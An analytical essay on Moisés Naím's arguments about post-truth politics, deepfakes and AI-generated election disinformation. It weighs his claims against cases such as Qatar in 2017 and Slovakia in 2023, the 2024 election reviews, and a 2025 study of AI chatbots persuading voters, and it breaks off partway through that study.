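# Moisés Naím on AI-Generated Disinformation, Deepfakes and Democratic Elections

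## Naím's account of post-truth politics before generative AI

Moisés Naím is a Venezuelan columnist and former government minister who writes about how political leaders gain, use and lose power. Since 2018 he has warned that artificial intelligence lets almost anyone forge convincing speech and video, and that such forgeries weaken elections and public trust in institutions. His statements about AI are few and short, but they rest on a longer argument about politics. He made that argument most fully in *The Revenge of Power: How Autocrats Are Reinventing Politics for the 21st Century*, published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released. The book is about elected leaders who turn against democracy. One of their main tools is what Naím calls post-truth, a kind of politics in which leaders blur the line between fact and falsehood until citizens stop expecting to tell them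 apart.

### Terms, and how a forgery is made

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. It needs no particular technology. People make cheap fakes without AI by cutting a speech so that its meaning changes, slowing a recording until the speaker sounds drunk, staging a scene, or putting a false caption on real footage. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

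The face-swapping method that hobbyists popularised in 2017 starts with many pictures of two people. One part of a neural network, the encoder, learns to compress a picture of either face into a short list of numbers that captures expression, head angle and lighting. Two decoders, one per person, learn to rebuild that person's face from those numbers. The forger films an actor, runs each frame through the encoder, and rebuilds the face with the target's decoder. The result is the target's face with the actor's expression, which the software blends back into the frame. Newer generators have learned how faces look and move from huge collections of images and video, so a forger often needs only one photograph and a written description.

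Voice cloning works similarly. Developers train a model on recordings of thousands of speakers until it can reduce a short sample of anyone's speech to a numerical profile of pitch, timbre and accent. A second network uses that profile and the forger's text to generate the sound. A few seconds of speech can be enough, and hours of politicians' speech are available online.

### A minister who misjudged Chávez

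Naím was Venezuela's minister of trade and industry before Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. He later served as an executive director of the World Bank, edited the magazine *Foreign Policy* for 14 years, and became a distinguished fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and an internationally syndicated columnist. In a March 2022 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Moisés Naím on the New Dynamics of Political Power*, he recalled misjudging Chávez in a column. He had argued that Chávez's policies were so at odds with what the country needed that he could not last, and that Venezuelans should let him serve out his term and then vote in someone else. By the time of the interview, Chávez and his chosen successor had held power for more than two decades. Naím concluded that a coup is a single event, in which generals announce on television that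 they run the country, while the decay he had failed to foresee is a process of small steps inside the administration, the legislature and the supreme court. Many of these steps are invisible to the public until the president controls everything that was supposed to control him.

### Why an autocrat bothers with elections

Naím writes about leaders he calls "3P autocrats", after populism, polarization and post-truth. David Allen Green (2022), in *The 3Ps politics and anglocentrism*, quotes the definition in Naím's book, which says they "reach power through a reasonably democratic election" and then use the three Ps to dismantle the checks on executive power.

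Naím told Democracy Paradox that the number of people living under democratic government had been falling for 15 years, yet there were elections everywhere, all the time, for every sort of office. Part of the explanation is that many of these elections are shams. Naím thinks rulers who know the result in advance still hold elections to gain legitimacy, the authority to govern that voters give a leader. A leader can earn it by winning an election or by governing well. In his view, governing well has become very hard, so leaders who disappoint in office cling to whatever else will make them look legitimate. In a radio interview a few weeks earlier, WNYC's *Populism, Polarization and Post-Truths*, he said that autocrats go to such lengths because they are weak in many ways and "need the facade of legitimacy".

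This picture of weak strongmen comes from his previous book, *The End of Power* (2013), where he argued that power had become easier to acquire, harder to use and easier to lose. *The Revenge of Power* is about how people who intended to keep their power reacted. In the introduction, he describes the result as a form of power that "mimics democracy while undermining it".

"The Dictator's New Playbook," an essay Naím adapted from the book for the March/April 2022 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, describes this mimicry in detail. Pseudo-elections keep the look of a vote without fair competition. Daniel Ortega held Nicaragua's 2021 election but jailed his main opponents in the months before it. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's side drew parliamentary districts that under-represented areas opposed to him. The essay also describes a pseudo-press. Newer dictators fine a newspaper until it cannot pay, or have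 a friendly businessman buy it, rather than sending censors into the newsroom as older ones did. Orbán's allies bought hundreds of Hungarian outlets, and the content changed so gradually that few people outside a small, politically alert circle noticed.

Naím does not say so, but it seems to follow that a leader who has to keep winning something that resembles an election has a much stronger interest in what ordinary citizens believe than a general who seizes the television station, because the general does not need the viewers to agree with him. The three Ps are ways for such a leader to influence those beliefs.

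### Populism and polarization

Naím sees populism as a technique for getting power that works with almost any ideology, and thinks the common view of it as an ideology is mistaken. The populist reduces every controversy to a fight between a noble people and a corrupt elite, and offers himself as the people's champion. Once voters accept that picture, he can present a court ruling against him or a hostile newspaper story as another trick by the elite, and justify each new power he takes as a way of protecting the people. Treating populism as a technique helps explain how Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Andrés Manuel López Obrador in Mexico could practice politics in such similar ways despite having next to nothing in common ideologically.

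Polarization follows from populism. Once the people and the elite are cast as enemies, the leader's priority is to sharpen the conflict, remove the middle ground and make compromise look like betrayal. In a healthy democracy a voter can back a president on taxes and oppose him on policing, but in a polarized one the leader decides which opinions make someone a true member of the people, and followers adopt them all, even when they contradict each other. Naím's example is Bolsonaro's supporters, who backed him both when he said there was no corruption in his government and when he said the corruption in his government was not his fault because he did not know about it.

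### Post-truth

All politicians lie to some extent, and Naím grants that cultivating a flattering public image has always required it. An ordinary liar wants his listeners to believe a false statement, so he needs them to keep caring whether statements are true. Post-truth, Naím writes, "denies the existence of a verifiable reality". Its chief purpose is to confuse people so badly that they struggle to tell truth from falsehood at all. In the book he calls it "the unembarrassed embrace of manipulation as a governing technique", a phrase Didi Kuo quoted in her *Washington Post* review, *How the world has been 'made safe for autocracy'*. The political theorist Saul Newman (2023) makes nearly the same distinction, arguing that the old political lie confirmed the moral authority of the rule it broke, and that under post-truth the rule has lost that authority.

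On Naím's account, a leader puts out so many lies and half-truths, and repeats them so often, that his followers come to accept a statement as true because he made it, whether or not it fits the facts. Evo Morales persuaded millions of Bolivians that limits on presidential terms violated a fundamental human right. Donald Trump persuaded many of his supporters that storming the US Capitol to stop the certification of an election was a defence of honest elections.

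Naím runs together two effects here that are worth separating. Some citizens no longer know what to believe and may give up trying, while others are entirely certain because their leader has told them what to believe. The same flood of falsehoods might well produce both effects in different people. But a forged video that convinces a leader's fans does a different kind of damage from one that makes everyone else doubt all videos, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

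Naím attributes the certainty of some followers to identity. He compares them to sports fans whose team is central to their sense of who they are. Criticism of the leader then feels like an attack on themselves, and reasoning with them is often hopeless. The damage to institutions begins with lost trust. When newspapers and other gatekeepers of public debate caught a politician lying, his reputation used to suffer. Naím argues that as people stopped trusting the gatekeepers, politicians could tell bald-faced lies with far less harm to their reputations.

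Naím discusses Chávez's television programme, *Aló Presidente*, at greater length than any other case. It ran weekly for most of Chávez's time in office. He told stories, sang, phoned Fidel Castro and denounced enemies, and in every episode he talked one-on-one with a few supporters about their lives. He would decry the price of chicken and then, in tears, embrace a woman who could not afford her children's school supplies. Naím thinks these moments did more for Chávez than the ideological tirades, because they turned followers into fans and fans into a political tribe. Chávez then used this devotion to dismantle the constitution's checks and balances. Naím cites a study by Venezuelan legal scholars, which found that the supreme court Chávez had packed issued 45,474 rulings between 2005 and 2013 and sided with the executive in every one.

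Chávez did not need a deepfake or any other forgery, because the woman and the tears were there in the studio. Adam Gopnik's May 2022 *New Yorker* review, *How to Build a Twenty-first-Century Tyrant*, adds that Chávez had no idea how to make chicken or school supplies cheaper, and that his fans were content with the gesture.

A second case in the book comes closer to disinformation in the strict sense. Modern Diplomacy's review of *The Revenge of Power* (2024) reproduces a passage on Narendra Modi's re-election in India. In it, Naím says that online rumours of beef-eating, a grave charge where many voters hold cows sacred, hurt dozens of politicians. He attributes much of the disinformation, though not all, to a campaign by Modi's party, the BJP, that painted the opposition Congress Party as pro-Muslim and pro-Pakistani. "It worked," he concludes, pointing to the BJP's landslide. The landslide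 is weak evidence, because a party can win by a wide margin for many reasons and the passage gives no way to tell how many votes the false rumours moved.

The method does not depend on the internet either. In *Age of the charlatans*, Naím and Quico Toro describe how Boris Johnson, as Brussels correspondent of the *Telegraph* in the 1990s, mocked European officials for crazy decisions they had not made, in stories that sold newspapers. Analysts of disinformation often distinguish its supply (how much false content people make and how cheaply) from the demand for it (how much people want to believe and share it). Naím does not use those words in his account of the three Ps, but he gives much more space there to fandom and resentment of elites, which are both sources of demand, than to the tools for making falsehoods.

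The three Ps form a loop. Populism casts a corrupt elite as the enemy. Polarization turns a political preference into an identity, which makes followers willing to take the leader's word over anyone else's. Post-truth then protects the leader from rebuttal, because followers already see any judge, reporter or statistician who produces contrary facts as part of that elite. They take each failed rebuttal as further proof that the elite is out to get the leader. The last two steps are a reconstruction from Naím's separate remarks, but he told Democracy Paradox that the three tools are intertwined and reinforce each other.

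### "The War on Truth"

Naím had developed most of these ideas before the book. By June 2020, in Forum 2000's *Moisés Naím #Forum2000online* (2020), he was calling populism, polarization and post-truth a toolkit for acquiring and keeping power, and saying that dialogue becomes very difficult when people cannot agree on basic facts. His column for the Spanish newspaper *El País* the previous October, *The war on truth* (Naím, 2019), is more about information itself. It starts from the observation that information is "both more cherished and more disdained than ever".

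Naím writes that people cherish information because digital technology lets companies and governments turn masses of once meaningless data into something they can use to run a business, cure a disease or decide who wins an election. He compares it to oil, which also becomes valuable only after refining. People also disdain information because the same techniques can be used to manipulate and defraud, so the public has more information than ever and trusts it less. He writes that some of those who control the technology know how to get people excited about a leader and make them detest the leader's rivals.

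Most of the column, though, is about attacks on the people who supply facts. Interested parties slander scientists instead of disputing the evidence on global warming or vaccines. Journalists are treated even worse. Naím counts more than 600 mentions of "fake news" by Trump on Twitter, and quotes A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the *New York Times*, who said that over 50 heads of government and other leaders, on five continents, had used the phrase to justify action against the press. He closes with Hannah Arendt's 1951 remark that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is someone for whom the distinction between fact and fiction no longer exists. In 2019 Naím was worried about the "fake news" accusation, and the column does not mention forged video, although he had written about it the year before. He did not write about generative AI at any length until 2023.

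### Is any of it new?

Gopnik admires the book's portraits of individual autocrats but finds it "a little unsatisfying" on the historical question. He asks what separates Beppe Grillo, the comedian who founded Italy's Five Star Movement, from Benito Mussolini, or Chávez from Juan and Evita Perón, who also had hazy ideas and a stock of populist gestures, and who used newsreels and tabloids much as Chávez used television. He also doubts that men such as Bolsonaro or Matteo Salvini belong in a history of autocracy, given how often voters who elect such leaders later vote them out.

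Naím had met the historical objection two months earlier, when the host of Democracy Paradox raised the examples of Hitler and Mussolini. He conceded most of it, saying that all three tools have existed "since time immemorial" and that post-truth is what people used to call propaganda. He claimed that three things were new: the way the tools now work together, their spread to every continent, and the participation of millions of private individuals in propaganda that governments used to run. The first claim is unsupported and doubtful, since the host had just pointed out that the interwar dictators combined the tools too. The third is much stronger, because Goebbels's ministry did not have millions of volunteers with the means to publish. AI also matters most to this third claim, because it depends on what a private person with a phone can make and send.

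In *The revenge of tyranny*, Naím partly addresses the question of leaders who lose. He argues that even aspiring autocrats who fail leave institutions weaker, which improves their chances at the next attempt. Gopnik is closer to this view than his questions suggest, since he ends up agreeing that there is a new type of leader who exploits elections, stays constantly on camera and changes villains when convenient.

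Another criticism is more damaging to Naím's account of post-truth. In the New York Journal of Books, the reviewer of *The Revenge of Power* argues that police crackdowns and long prison terms, not propaganda, keep most Russians and Chinese in line. Russia after the invasion of Ukraine supports this view, since police there arrested people for holding up blank sheets of paper, as Gopnik mentions. Naím does acknowledge the role of force, for example in his account of Ortega's jailed opponents. But where the state can imprison anyone who objects, it is hard to tell how much lies contribute to its control. His theory is more convincing in countries like India and Brazil, where the leader still has to win votes.

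## How Naím says AI changes political deception

Hugo Chávez moved his audience with real tears, and on Naím's account Narendra Modi's party needed only rumours. If such methods already worked, AI must add something to them to count as a new danger. Naím described what he thinks it adds in two newspaper columns, a few interviews and a book about con men between 2018 and 2025, and his emphasis shifted a good deal over that time.

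### The 2018 column on deepfakes

In *It Started With Porn*, a column for *El País*, Naím (2018) starts with the pornographic videos that appeared online in late 2017 with the faces of Scarlett Johansson, Taylor Swift and Katy Perry. Forgers soon targeted Angela Merkel, Donald Trump and Mauricio Macri, then president of Argentina. Naím acknowledges that doctored images are old. Authoritarian governments used to remove disgraced leaders from official photographs, and Photoshop dates from 1990. He considers deepfakes much more dangerous because within a year they had become so realistic that nobody could recognise one without "sophisticated verification programs", and because anyone could get the technology. He calls this wide availability perhaps the biggest danger of all.

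Naím's claim about realism overstated what the technology could do at the time. He mentions a video in which Barack Obama appears to say things he never said, probably the one that BuzzFeed released as a warning in April 2018. The comedian Jordan Peele voiced that video by impersonating Obama. A forger in 2018 who could not do impressions would have struggled to make a candidate say something new in a convincing voice. Naím's claim about access was more accurate, since hobbyists could already download a free face-swapping program, though using it took patience.

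Most of the harms Naím imagines have nothing to do with elections. A jilted man humiliates the woman who left him, students fake a compromising video of a teacher, and extortionists threaten a company. A forged video of police beating an elderly protester sets off street fighting, and a religious leader seems to tell his followers to attack another faith. Naím devotes two sentences to elections. He predicts that releasing a video of a presidential candidate "saying or doing reprehensible things" shortly before the vote will certainly become a more common trick. He adds that the opponent's most radical followers can make and spread the video without the opponent's approval.

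Naím does not explain why the forger would wait until just before the vote, but waiting leaves the victim's campaign little time to respond. The campaign has to find the forgery, show that it is false, and reach the people who saw it. It has only a few hours to do this if the video is released the evening before the vote, rather than a month earlier. Some countries also forbid campaigning in the final day or two, so the victim may not be free to answer. Countries very rarely rerun an election because a correction arrived late.

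Naím's brief remark about followers is important because a party that forges a video risks prosecution and scandal, while an anonymous supporter risks very little. The candidate who benefits can then truthfully say he knew nothing about it. The remark also fits Naím's later point that millions of private individuals now take part in propaganda.

Naím ends the column with the much larger claim that as people lose the ability to tell truth from lies, they also lose trust in institutions and democracy. He doesn't say how this would happen, but a quotation he used a year later partly explains it. *Estas son las paradojas de la información en la era digital*, the Spanish text of his 2019 column on information, cites Alan Rusbridger, the former editor of the *Guardian*, who said that a society cannot have debates, laws, courts or science if its members cannot agree on what is a real fact. This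 explains why such disagreement would harm institutions, but not why forged videos would cause it, when party loyalty and ordinary liars can cause it without them.

Forgery can also create distrust in a way the 2018 column leaves out. Once people know that fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Naím came close to this idea in 2019, when he wrote about leaders who call accurate reporting "fake news", but he did not connect that accusation with deepfakes.

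### The Qatar example

Naím uses a 2017 case from the Persian Gulf to show that the danger was "not hypothetical". He writes that a video showed the emir of Qatar, Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, praising Hamas, Hezbollah, the Muslim Brotherhood and Iran in a speech he had never given. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt responded by breaking off relations and imposing a blockade by air, sea and land. Naím concedes that the video was not a deepfake, but he thinks it was enough to escalate an already simmering conflict.

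According to news reports from the time, hackers broke into the state-run Qatar News Agency on the night of 23 to 24 May 2017 and published a written story that attributed the remarks to the emir, supposedly from a military graduation ceremony. He had attended the ceremony, and real footage of him there went out with the false quotations running as text along the bottom of the screen. That makes the footage a cheap fake rather than a deepfake, because nobody had forged the emir's face or voice.

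Qatar's government announced the hack within hours. Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting the remarks, and the four governments cut ties on 5 June, almost two weeks after the denial. In July the *Washington Post* reported that, according to US intelligence officials, the Emirati government had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. The quarrel also long predated the speech. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014, and the four governments' demands after the break included the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, which had annoyed them for years.

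So the forgery probably did not deceive the governments that acted on it. It looks more like a pretext, and if the *Post*'s sources were right, one of those governments had ordered it. The case does show that invented words can be used to justify a real and damaging act, in this instance a blockade that lasted until January 2021. But it is poor evidence for the rest of the column, because no voters were involved and the forgery did not need to be realistic. It had the authority of a state news agency, which not everyone can break into.

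Naím could reply that if a few lines of text did this much damage, a convincing video would do more. That follows only when people act because they believe what they see, since a government looking for an excuse will accept a bad forgery as readily as a good one.

### What changed his mind about AI

Naím said little about AI in the next few years. In 2022 Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos and asked where power would lie in five years. In the transcript, GZERO Media's *Latin America Faces Perfect Storm for Nasty Politics*, Naím replies that power will continue to be concentrated in "algorithms and leaders and their followers", and that he does not know which industries or places will anchor it. When Bremmer asked whether AI would centralise power, Naím answered, "It's both." He did not mention disinformation.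 The summary above the transcript says he believes the locus of power will shift from geography to AI, which is much firmer than anything he told Bremmer.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and six months later Naím published the column *This time it's different*, his longest statement on AI. He begins by saying that it is wise to doubt any technology that people say will change everything, because most such breakthroughs disappoint and something else soon overtakes them. He makes an exception for AI, partly because of the range of things the new systems can do and the range of people they will affect, from scientists to singers to autocrats. He is also struck by how fast ChatGPT spread, citing the bank UBS's figures that it reached 100 million active users in two months, while TikTok took nine months and Instagram two and a half years. Insiders' fear impresses him too. Tom Siebel, the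 head of an AI company, had called the risks "terrifying", and a group of experts had just asked for a moratorium on research.

These are decent reasons to think that AI will matter, but they have less to do with deception. A hundred million people tried ChatGPT because it was free and useful or amusing, and we can't infer from that number whether a lie written with ChatGPT fools more people than one written without it.

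The column's discussion of voices bears most directly on deception. Naím says that AI can reproduce a voice so well that nobody can detect the imitation, and that it can learn a person's voice and use it in conversation with someone who does not know that a computer is talking. He does not dwell on the large difference between the two. The deepfake in his 2018 column is a recording that many people watch and a journalist can examine afterwards. A fake conversation has one listener, adjusts to whatever she says, and may leave no record for a fact-checker to find.

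Naím also names different culprits in the two years. In 2018 he worried mostly about private people with a grudge or a cause. In his 2023 column, which does not mention elections, he expects "dictators, terrorists, scammers and criminals" to exploit AI within a very short time, "with dire consequences for humanity". He could be right about both groups, since a cheap tool is useful to amateurs and professionals alike. But private individuals would leave behind scattered hoaxes that are hard to trace to anyone known, while states and gangs would run organised campaigns.

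Naím balances the warning with a principle he has repeated ever since. "All technology is dual," he writes, citing Gutenberg's printing press, which people used to print both the Bible and *Mein Kampf*. He had told Bremmer that all technologies are double-edged swords. He used the phrase again in AS/COA's *Democracy Dialogues*, a conversation about AI and Latin American democracy, and added that both governments and activists can use such tools. Because the principle is true of nearly everything, it gives little reason to think that AI helps liars more than it helps the people who expose them, and a warning about democracy needs such a reason. The closest Naím comes to giving one is his view that past attempts to contain the misuse of new technologies have failed.

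By 2024 Naím was describing the harm as already happening. In an interview with the Spanish news agency EFE, given while Joe Biden was still running for re-election, he said that he viewed AI with enthusiasm and fear. He expected it to open marvellous doors in health and education, but said that "we are seeing" people use it to create confusion and terrible propaganda. He gave no example. He also said that the coming presidential election would define the future of the United States and much of the world, but he did not link the election to AI.

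AI also did not become a regular theme of his journalism. *Columnas*, the archive on Naím's website, lists columns from 2023 into 2025 that open on climate finance, arms spending, the Arctic, Javier Milei and Venezuela, but none after the May 2023 piece opens on AI. In a column on the 2024 elections, Naím begins by observing that governing parties lost vote share in every developed country that voted that year, and he attributes this to a visceral rejection of whoever has been in power. When Pablo Blázquez interviewed him for the magazine *Ethic* in 2026, in *Democracy does not disappear overnight; it is first hollowed out from within*, the announced subjects were Iran, Trump, Netanyahu and geopolitics. Naím plainly regards AI as one large force among several and has not made it the centre of his account of democratic decline.

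### Con men who do not persuade

Naím's most interesting contribution to the subject may be *Charlatans* (Naím and Toro, 2025), though the book is mostly about something else. He and his co-author, the journalist Quico Toro, argue that today's swindlers exploit the same weaknesses in human thinking as the snake-oil salesmen of the old West, but reach a worldwide audience. Naím and Toro distinguish the charlatan, a public figure who builds a lasting relationship with his victims, from the ordinary fraudster, who takes the money and disappears. The people a charlatan exploits most are often his fiercest defenders.

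According to the Kirkus review of *Charlatans*, the book argues that social isolation leaves people open to exploitation, and that AI, which can "feign the intimacy of a friend", gives hucksters new ways to play on their hopes. Other commentators make stronger claims of their own. Rice (2025), reviewing the book for the *Washington Independent Review of Books*, says that AI will automate the whole process, and the podcaster Andrew Keen writes in his notes on an interview with Toro that AI and algorithms can now pick out victims with unprecedented precision.

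The book's central claim is psychological. Rice quotes a passage in which Naím and Toro write, "Persuasion never enters into the equation." In *Can You Spot the Charlatans Hiding in Your Feed?*, their summary of the book, they say that almost everyone has one or two beliefs they cannot bear to see questioned, such as a religious faith, a hope of getting rich or the greatness of the nation. A charlatan voices that belief with passion, and his listeners then trust the next thing he says because of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with us and resist evidence that does not.

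This fits poorly with one scenario in the 2018 column, a forged video of a candidate released on the eve of a vote. The video has to show him doing something so vile that people who meant to vote for him stay at home. If people mostly accept what they already believe, his admirers will find reasons to reject the video, and his enemies were never going to vote for him. That leaves the voters without strong feelings, who may be few in a polarised country, though a few votes can decide a close election. The column's other scenarios fit better. A fake video of police brutality would inflame people who already thought the police were brutal, and the false quotations from the emir were useful to governments that already wanted a break with Qatar.

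"Never" is too strong, even for charlatans. The book's oldest case is Mamugnà, an alchemist whom the Venetian senate took on in 1589, during a fiscal crisis, in the hope that he could make gold. In McBrien and Toro's *Why We Fall for Charlatans, with Quico Toro* (2025), an interview for the Lawfare podcast, Toro says that Mamugnà "didn't convince the senators of Venice of anything" and only connected with their dream that the city would stay rich. Yet Toro and Naím also report that he used sleight of hand to convince the senators of his powers. The senators already wanted gold, but Mamugnà still had to persuade them that he could make it.

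Farm Bank, a modern case from the book, has the same structure. Mehmet Aydın, a young Turkish man, offered city dwellers who missed the countryside an online farming game that claimed to invest their money in real farms. It was a Ponzi scheme, which paid early investors with money from later ones, and Toro and Naím say it took about $250 million from 132,000 people. Its customers were already nostalgic, but Aydın had to convince them that the farms were real. He did so with patriotic television commercials, prompt early payments and, as Toro told McBrien, shops that sold cheese and honey from elsewhere.

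Deception still matters when victims want to believe, because it falsely convinces them that the swindler can give them what they want. But flimsy evidence can be enough. A conjuring trick persuaded the Venetian senate, and jars of honey persuaded victims in Turkey. If political followers are similar, a more lifelike video adds little to a leader's hold over them, and Naím's emphasis on realism in 2018 was misplaced.

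Finding the right people, and keeping them, is harder. Toro attributes the recent boom in charlatans to technology that makes such people easier to find. On KQED's *Why Do We Fall for Charlatans?*, he said that for thousands of years there were only two kinds of charlatan, those who promised health and those who promised wealth, because a man on a soapbox had to offer something everybody wanted. Technology now lets a swindler target a narrow group with an unusual longing, such as Turks who miss the soil. False content can also help a swindler find followers. Brian Kolfage, an American veteran in the book, ran websites full of fake news and conservative clickbait before he raised millions of dollars from the public for a border wall and kept some of it. The stories probably gathered people who already supported the wall in one place, rather than persuading anyone new.

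Keeping followers takes time and attention, which have always been scarce. Chávez could talk to only a few supporters in each episode of his television programme, while the rest watched. A conversational AI could give each of them a patient, flattering companion at very little cost, perhaps in the leader's own voice. Neither Naím nor Toro has said that politicians will do this, and *Charlatans* is about gurus and crypto swindlers, so it is not evidence about voters. Still, the possibility follows from the book's argument when combined with the conversational AI described in the 2023 column, and it is a different danger from a fake video on the eve of an election.

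### The position as testable claims

The texts above contain eight claims by Naím about AI and politics that evidence could support or refute, though he has never set them out as a list. Some could be true even if others are false. For example, forgeries could be realistic, cheap and common without changing any election result.

1. People cannot tell a good forgery from a genuine recording without technical help (2018, and for voices 2023). Experiments that ask people to sort real clips from fake ones can test this.
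2. Anyone can make a convincing forgery (2018). The test is who made the known political deepfakes, and with what skill and money.
3. Forged videos of candidates become a common trick shortly before elections (2018). Researchers can count them and date them.
4. Some of these come from a candidate's followers, acting without permission (2018). This is hard to check when the forger is anonymous.
5. Forgeries change what people do, by moving votes or by setting off violence and conflicts between states (2018). A large audience is not enough here, since people may watch a video without believing it or acting on it.
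6. Forgeries weaken trust in institutions and in democracy (2018). Trust also falls for many other reasons, so a decline in the polls would not prove the point.
7. Dictators, terrorists, scammers and criminals exploit AI soon after 2023, with grave results (2023). The first half is much easier to confirm than the second.
8. AI that imitates friendship makes isolated people easier to exploit (2025). For politics, the useful comparison is between the effect of a conversation with an AI system and the effect of a forged image or recording.

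## The case that the threat was overstated, and the elections of 2024 to 2026

More than 60 countries, with over half the world's population, held elections in 2024. By then almost anyone could clone a voice or generate a picture for a few dollars, so the year was a fair test of Naím's 2018 prediction that forged videos of candidates would become a common trick just before a vote. Most researchers who reviewed the year thought the alarm had been excessive. The Munich Security Conference judged the impact of AI disinformation negligible. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that older sources of influence had mattered more.

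### Seventy-eight uses of AI

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, made a detailed case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They sorted all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections by apparent intent. They counted a fake of a candidate saying something he had not said as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question, or a speech that a candidate openly translated with AI. Half the cases, 39, were not deceptive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed his remarks and had a clone of his own voice read them to voters.

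This finding is less reassuring than it sounds because the database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and people notice an open use of AI more easily than a successful deception. The maker's intent is also weak evidence of the effect on the audience, since a parody can fool people once someone reposts it without making clear that it is a joke. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have gaps, but point out that a similar German Marshall Fund list, which started earlier, had only 133 entries.

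Their comparison with cheap fakes is stronger. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Forgers were still using the old methods most of the time. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In India someone took a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win, and cut out the word "not".

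Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the popularity of such crude work to demand. People look for content that fits what they already think and are less sceptical of it, so a false story mostly reaches partisans who agree with it and does not have to be well made. Convincing the other side is extremely hard with or without AI, and more false stories just compete for the same partisans' attention. This is close to the view of persuasion in *Charlatans*. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the argument may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

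The economist Sergei Guriev reached a similar verdict in a December 2024 essay for Project Syndicate. In the version published by The Japan Times, he says that AI-made disinformation had clearly spread online but "did not have a substantial destabilizing impact on democracy in 2024". He is much less sure why. He suggests that social media users may have become more discerning, or that fact-checkers and platforms, with the obvious exception of Elon Musk's X, may have got better at stopping falsehoods.

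If demand is what limits disinformation, better fakes should not change later elections much. But if Guriev's guesses are right, 2024 went well partly because of defences that a company or government can remove, and later elections may not have them.

### What a lower price buys

Two figures are often cited together as evidence that disinformation is getting cheaper, but they are prices for different things and do not show that costs fell by three quarters in a year. In 2023 a developer using the name Nea Paw spent about $400 building CounterCloud, an experimental system that found news articles online, wrote replies and invented journalists to sign them. In 2024 the journalist Jack Brewster paid a freelancer $105 for a website that automatically rewrote news stories as propaganda for a US Senate candidate. Brewster's purchase does show that an automated propaganda site can be inexpensive.

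The Knight comparison does not really answer this, because it looks only at the cost of individual forgeries. A voice actor can imitate a president for a few hundred dollars, so AI saves very little on a single video. It saves far more on bulk text, since nobody can hire people to write thousands of articles a day for $105.

Kapoor and Narayanan's better answer is that the hard part has always been getting people to look at false content, and AI does not make that cheaper. The robocall that imitated Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 illustrates this. Paul Carpenter, a magician who made the recording for a political consultant, said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. The consultant then had to get the call to thousands of phones, which drew the attention of regulators, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. The American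 Prospect (2026) judged that the call had limited impact.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 is harder for the sceptics to explain. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes the researcher Darren Linvill, who said the stories were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An outlet that publishes a false story delivers it to its existing readers, so here AI did help with distribution. Publication alone doesn't show how many people read the stories or believed them.

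### Slovakia, and the problem of counting votes

People who think a deepfake has already decided an election usually cite Slovakia's, held on 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, when the law restricted campaigning, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both said the recording was fake. Fortune (2024) mentions that the forged clips were also about raising the price of beer. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer.

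The timing was exactly what Naím had described. But Smer had led most polls for months, and it won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. Nobody has shown that the recording swayed anywhere near that many voters. The exit polls do not show this, though they are usually cited as evidence because they put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead and made its defeat a surprise. Pollsters question people after they have voted, so anyone whom the recording had turned against Šimečka would already have told them so. The gap between the exit polls and the count must come from something else, such as Smer voters who declined to answer.

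In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024) argue that the fixation on one recording hides more important causes. Slovaks had unusually low trust in their institutions, and prominent politicians had spread pro-Russian falsehoods for years. This is another explanation based on demand, and it does not prove that the recording had no effect. The recording could have changed a few thousand voters' minds without anyone being able to tell from the result.

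An opinion column in The Japan Times (2024) uses this difficulty to argue against the sceptics. It claims that officials expect a single viral fake that everyone can see, while AI may be disrupting elections in ways nobody has noticed. That may well be true, but a lack of visible effects is not evidence of hidden ones. Experiments are better at detecting small effects because the researcher controls who sees what.

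### Experiments on persuasion

The experiments of 2025 count against the sceptics more than the elections of 2024 do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Benjamin Lewis and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their preference between two leading candidates on a 100-point scale. Each participant then chatted with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates, and rated them again.

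About two months before the 2024 election, researchers tested how well AI models could persuade 2,306 Americans. The model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was about four times what earlier researchers had measured for video advertisements. In tests before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The models were polite and relied mostly on facts and evidence, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

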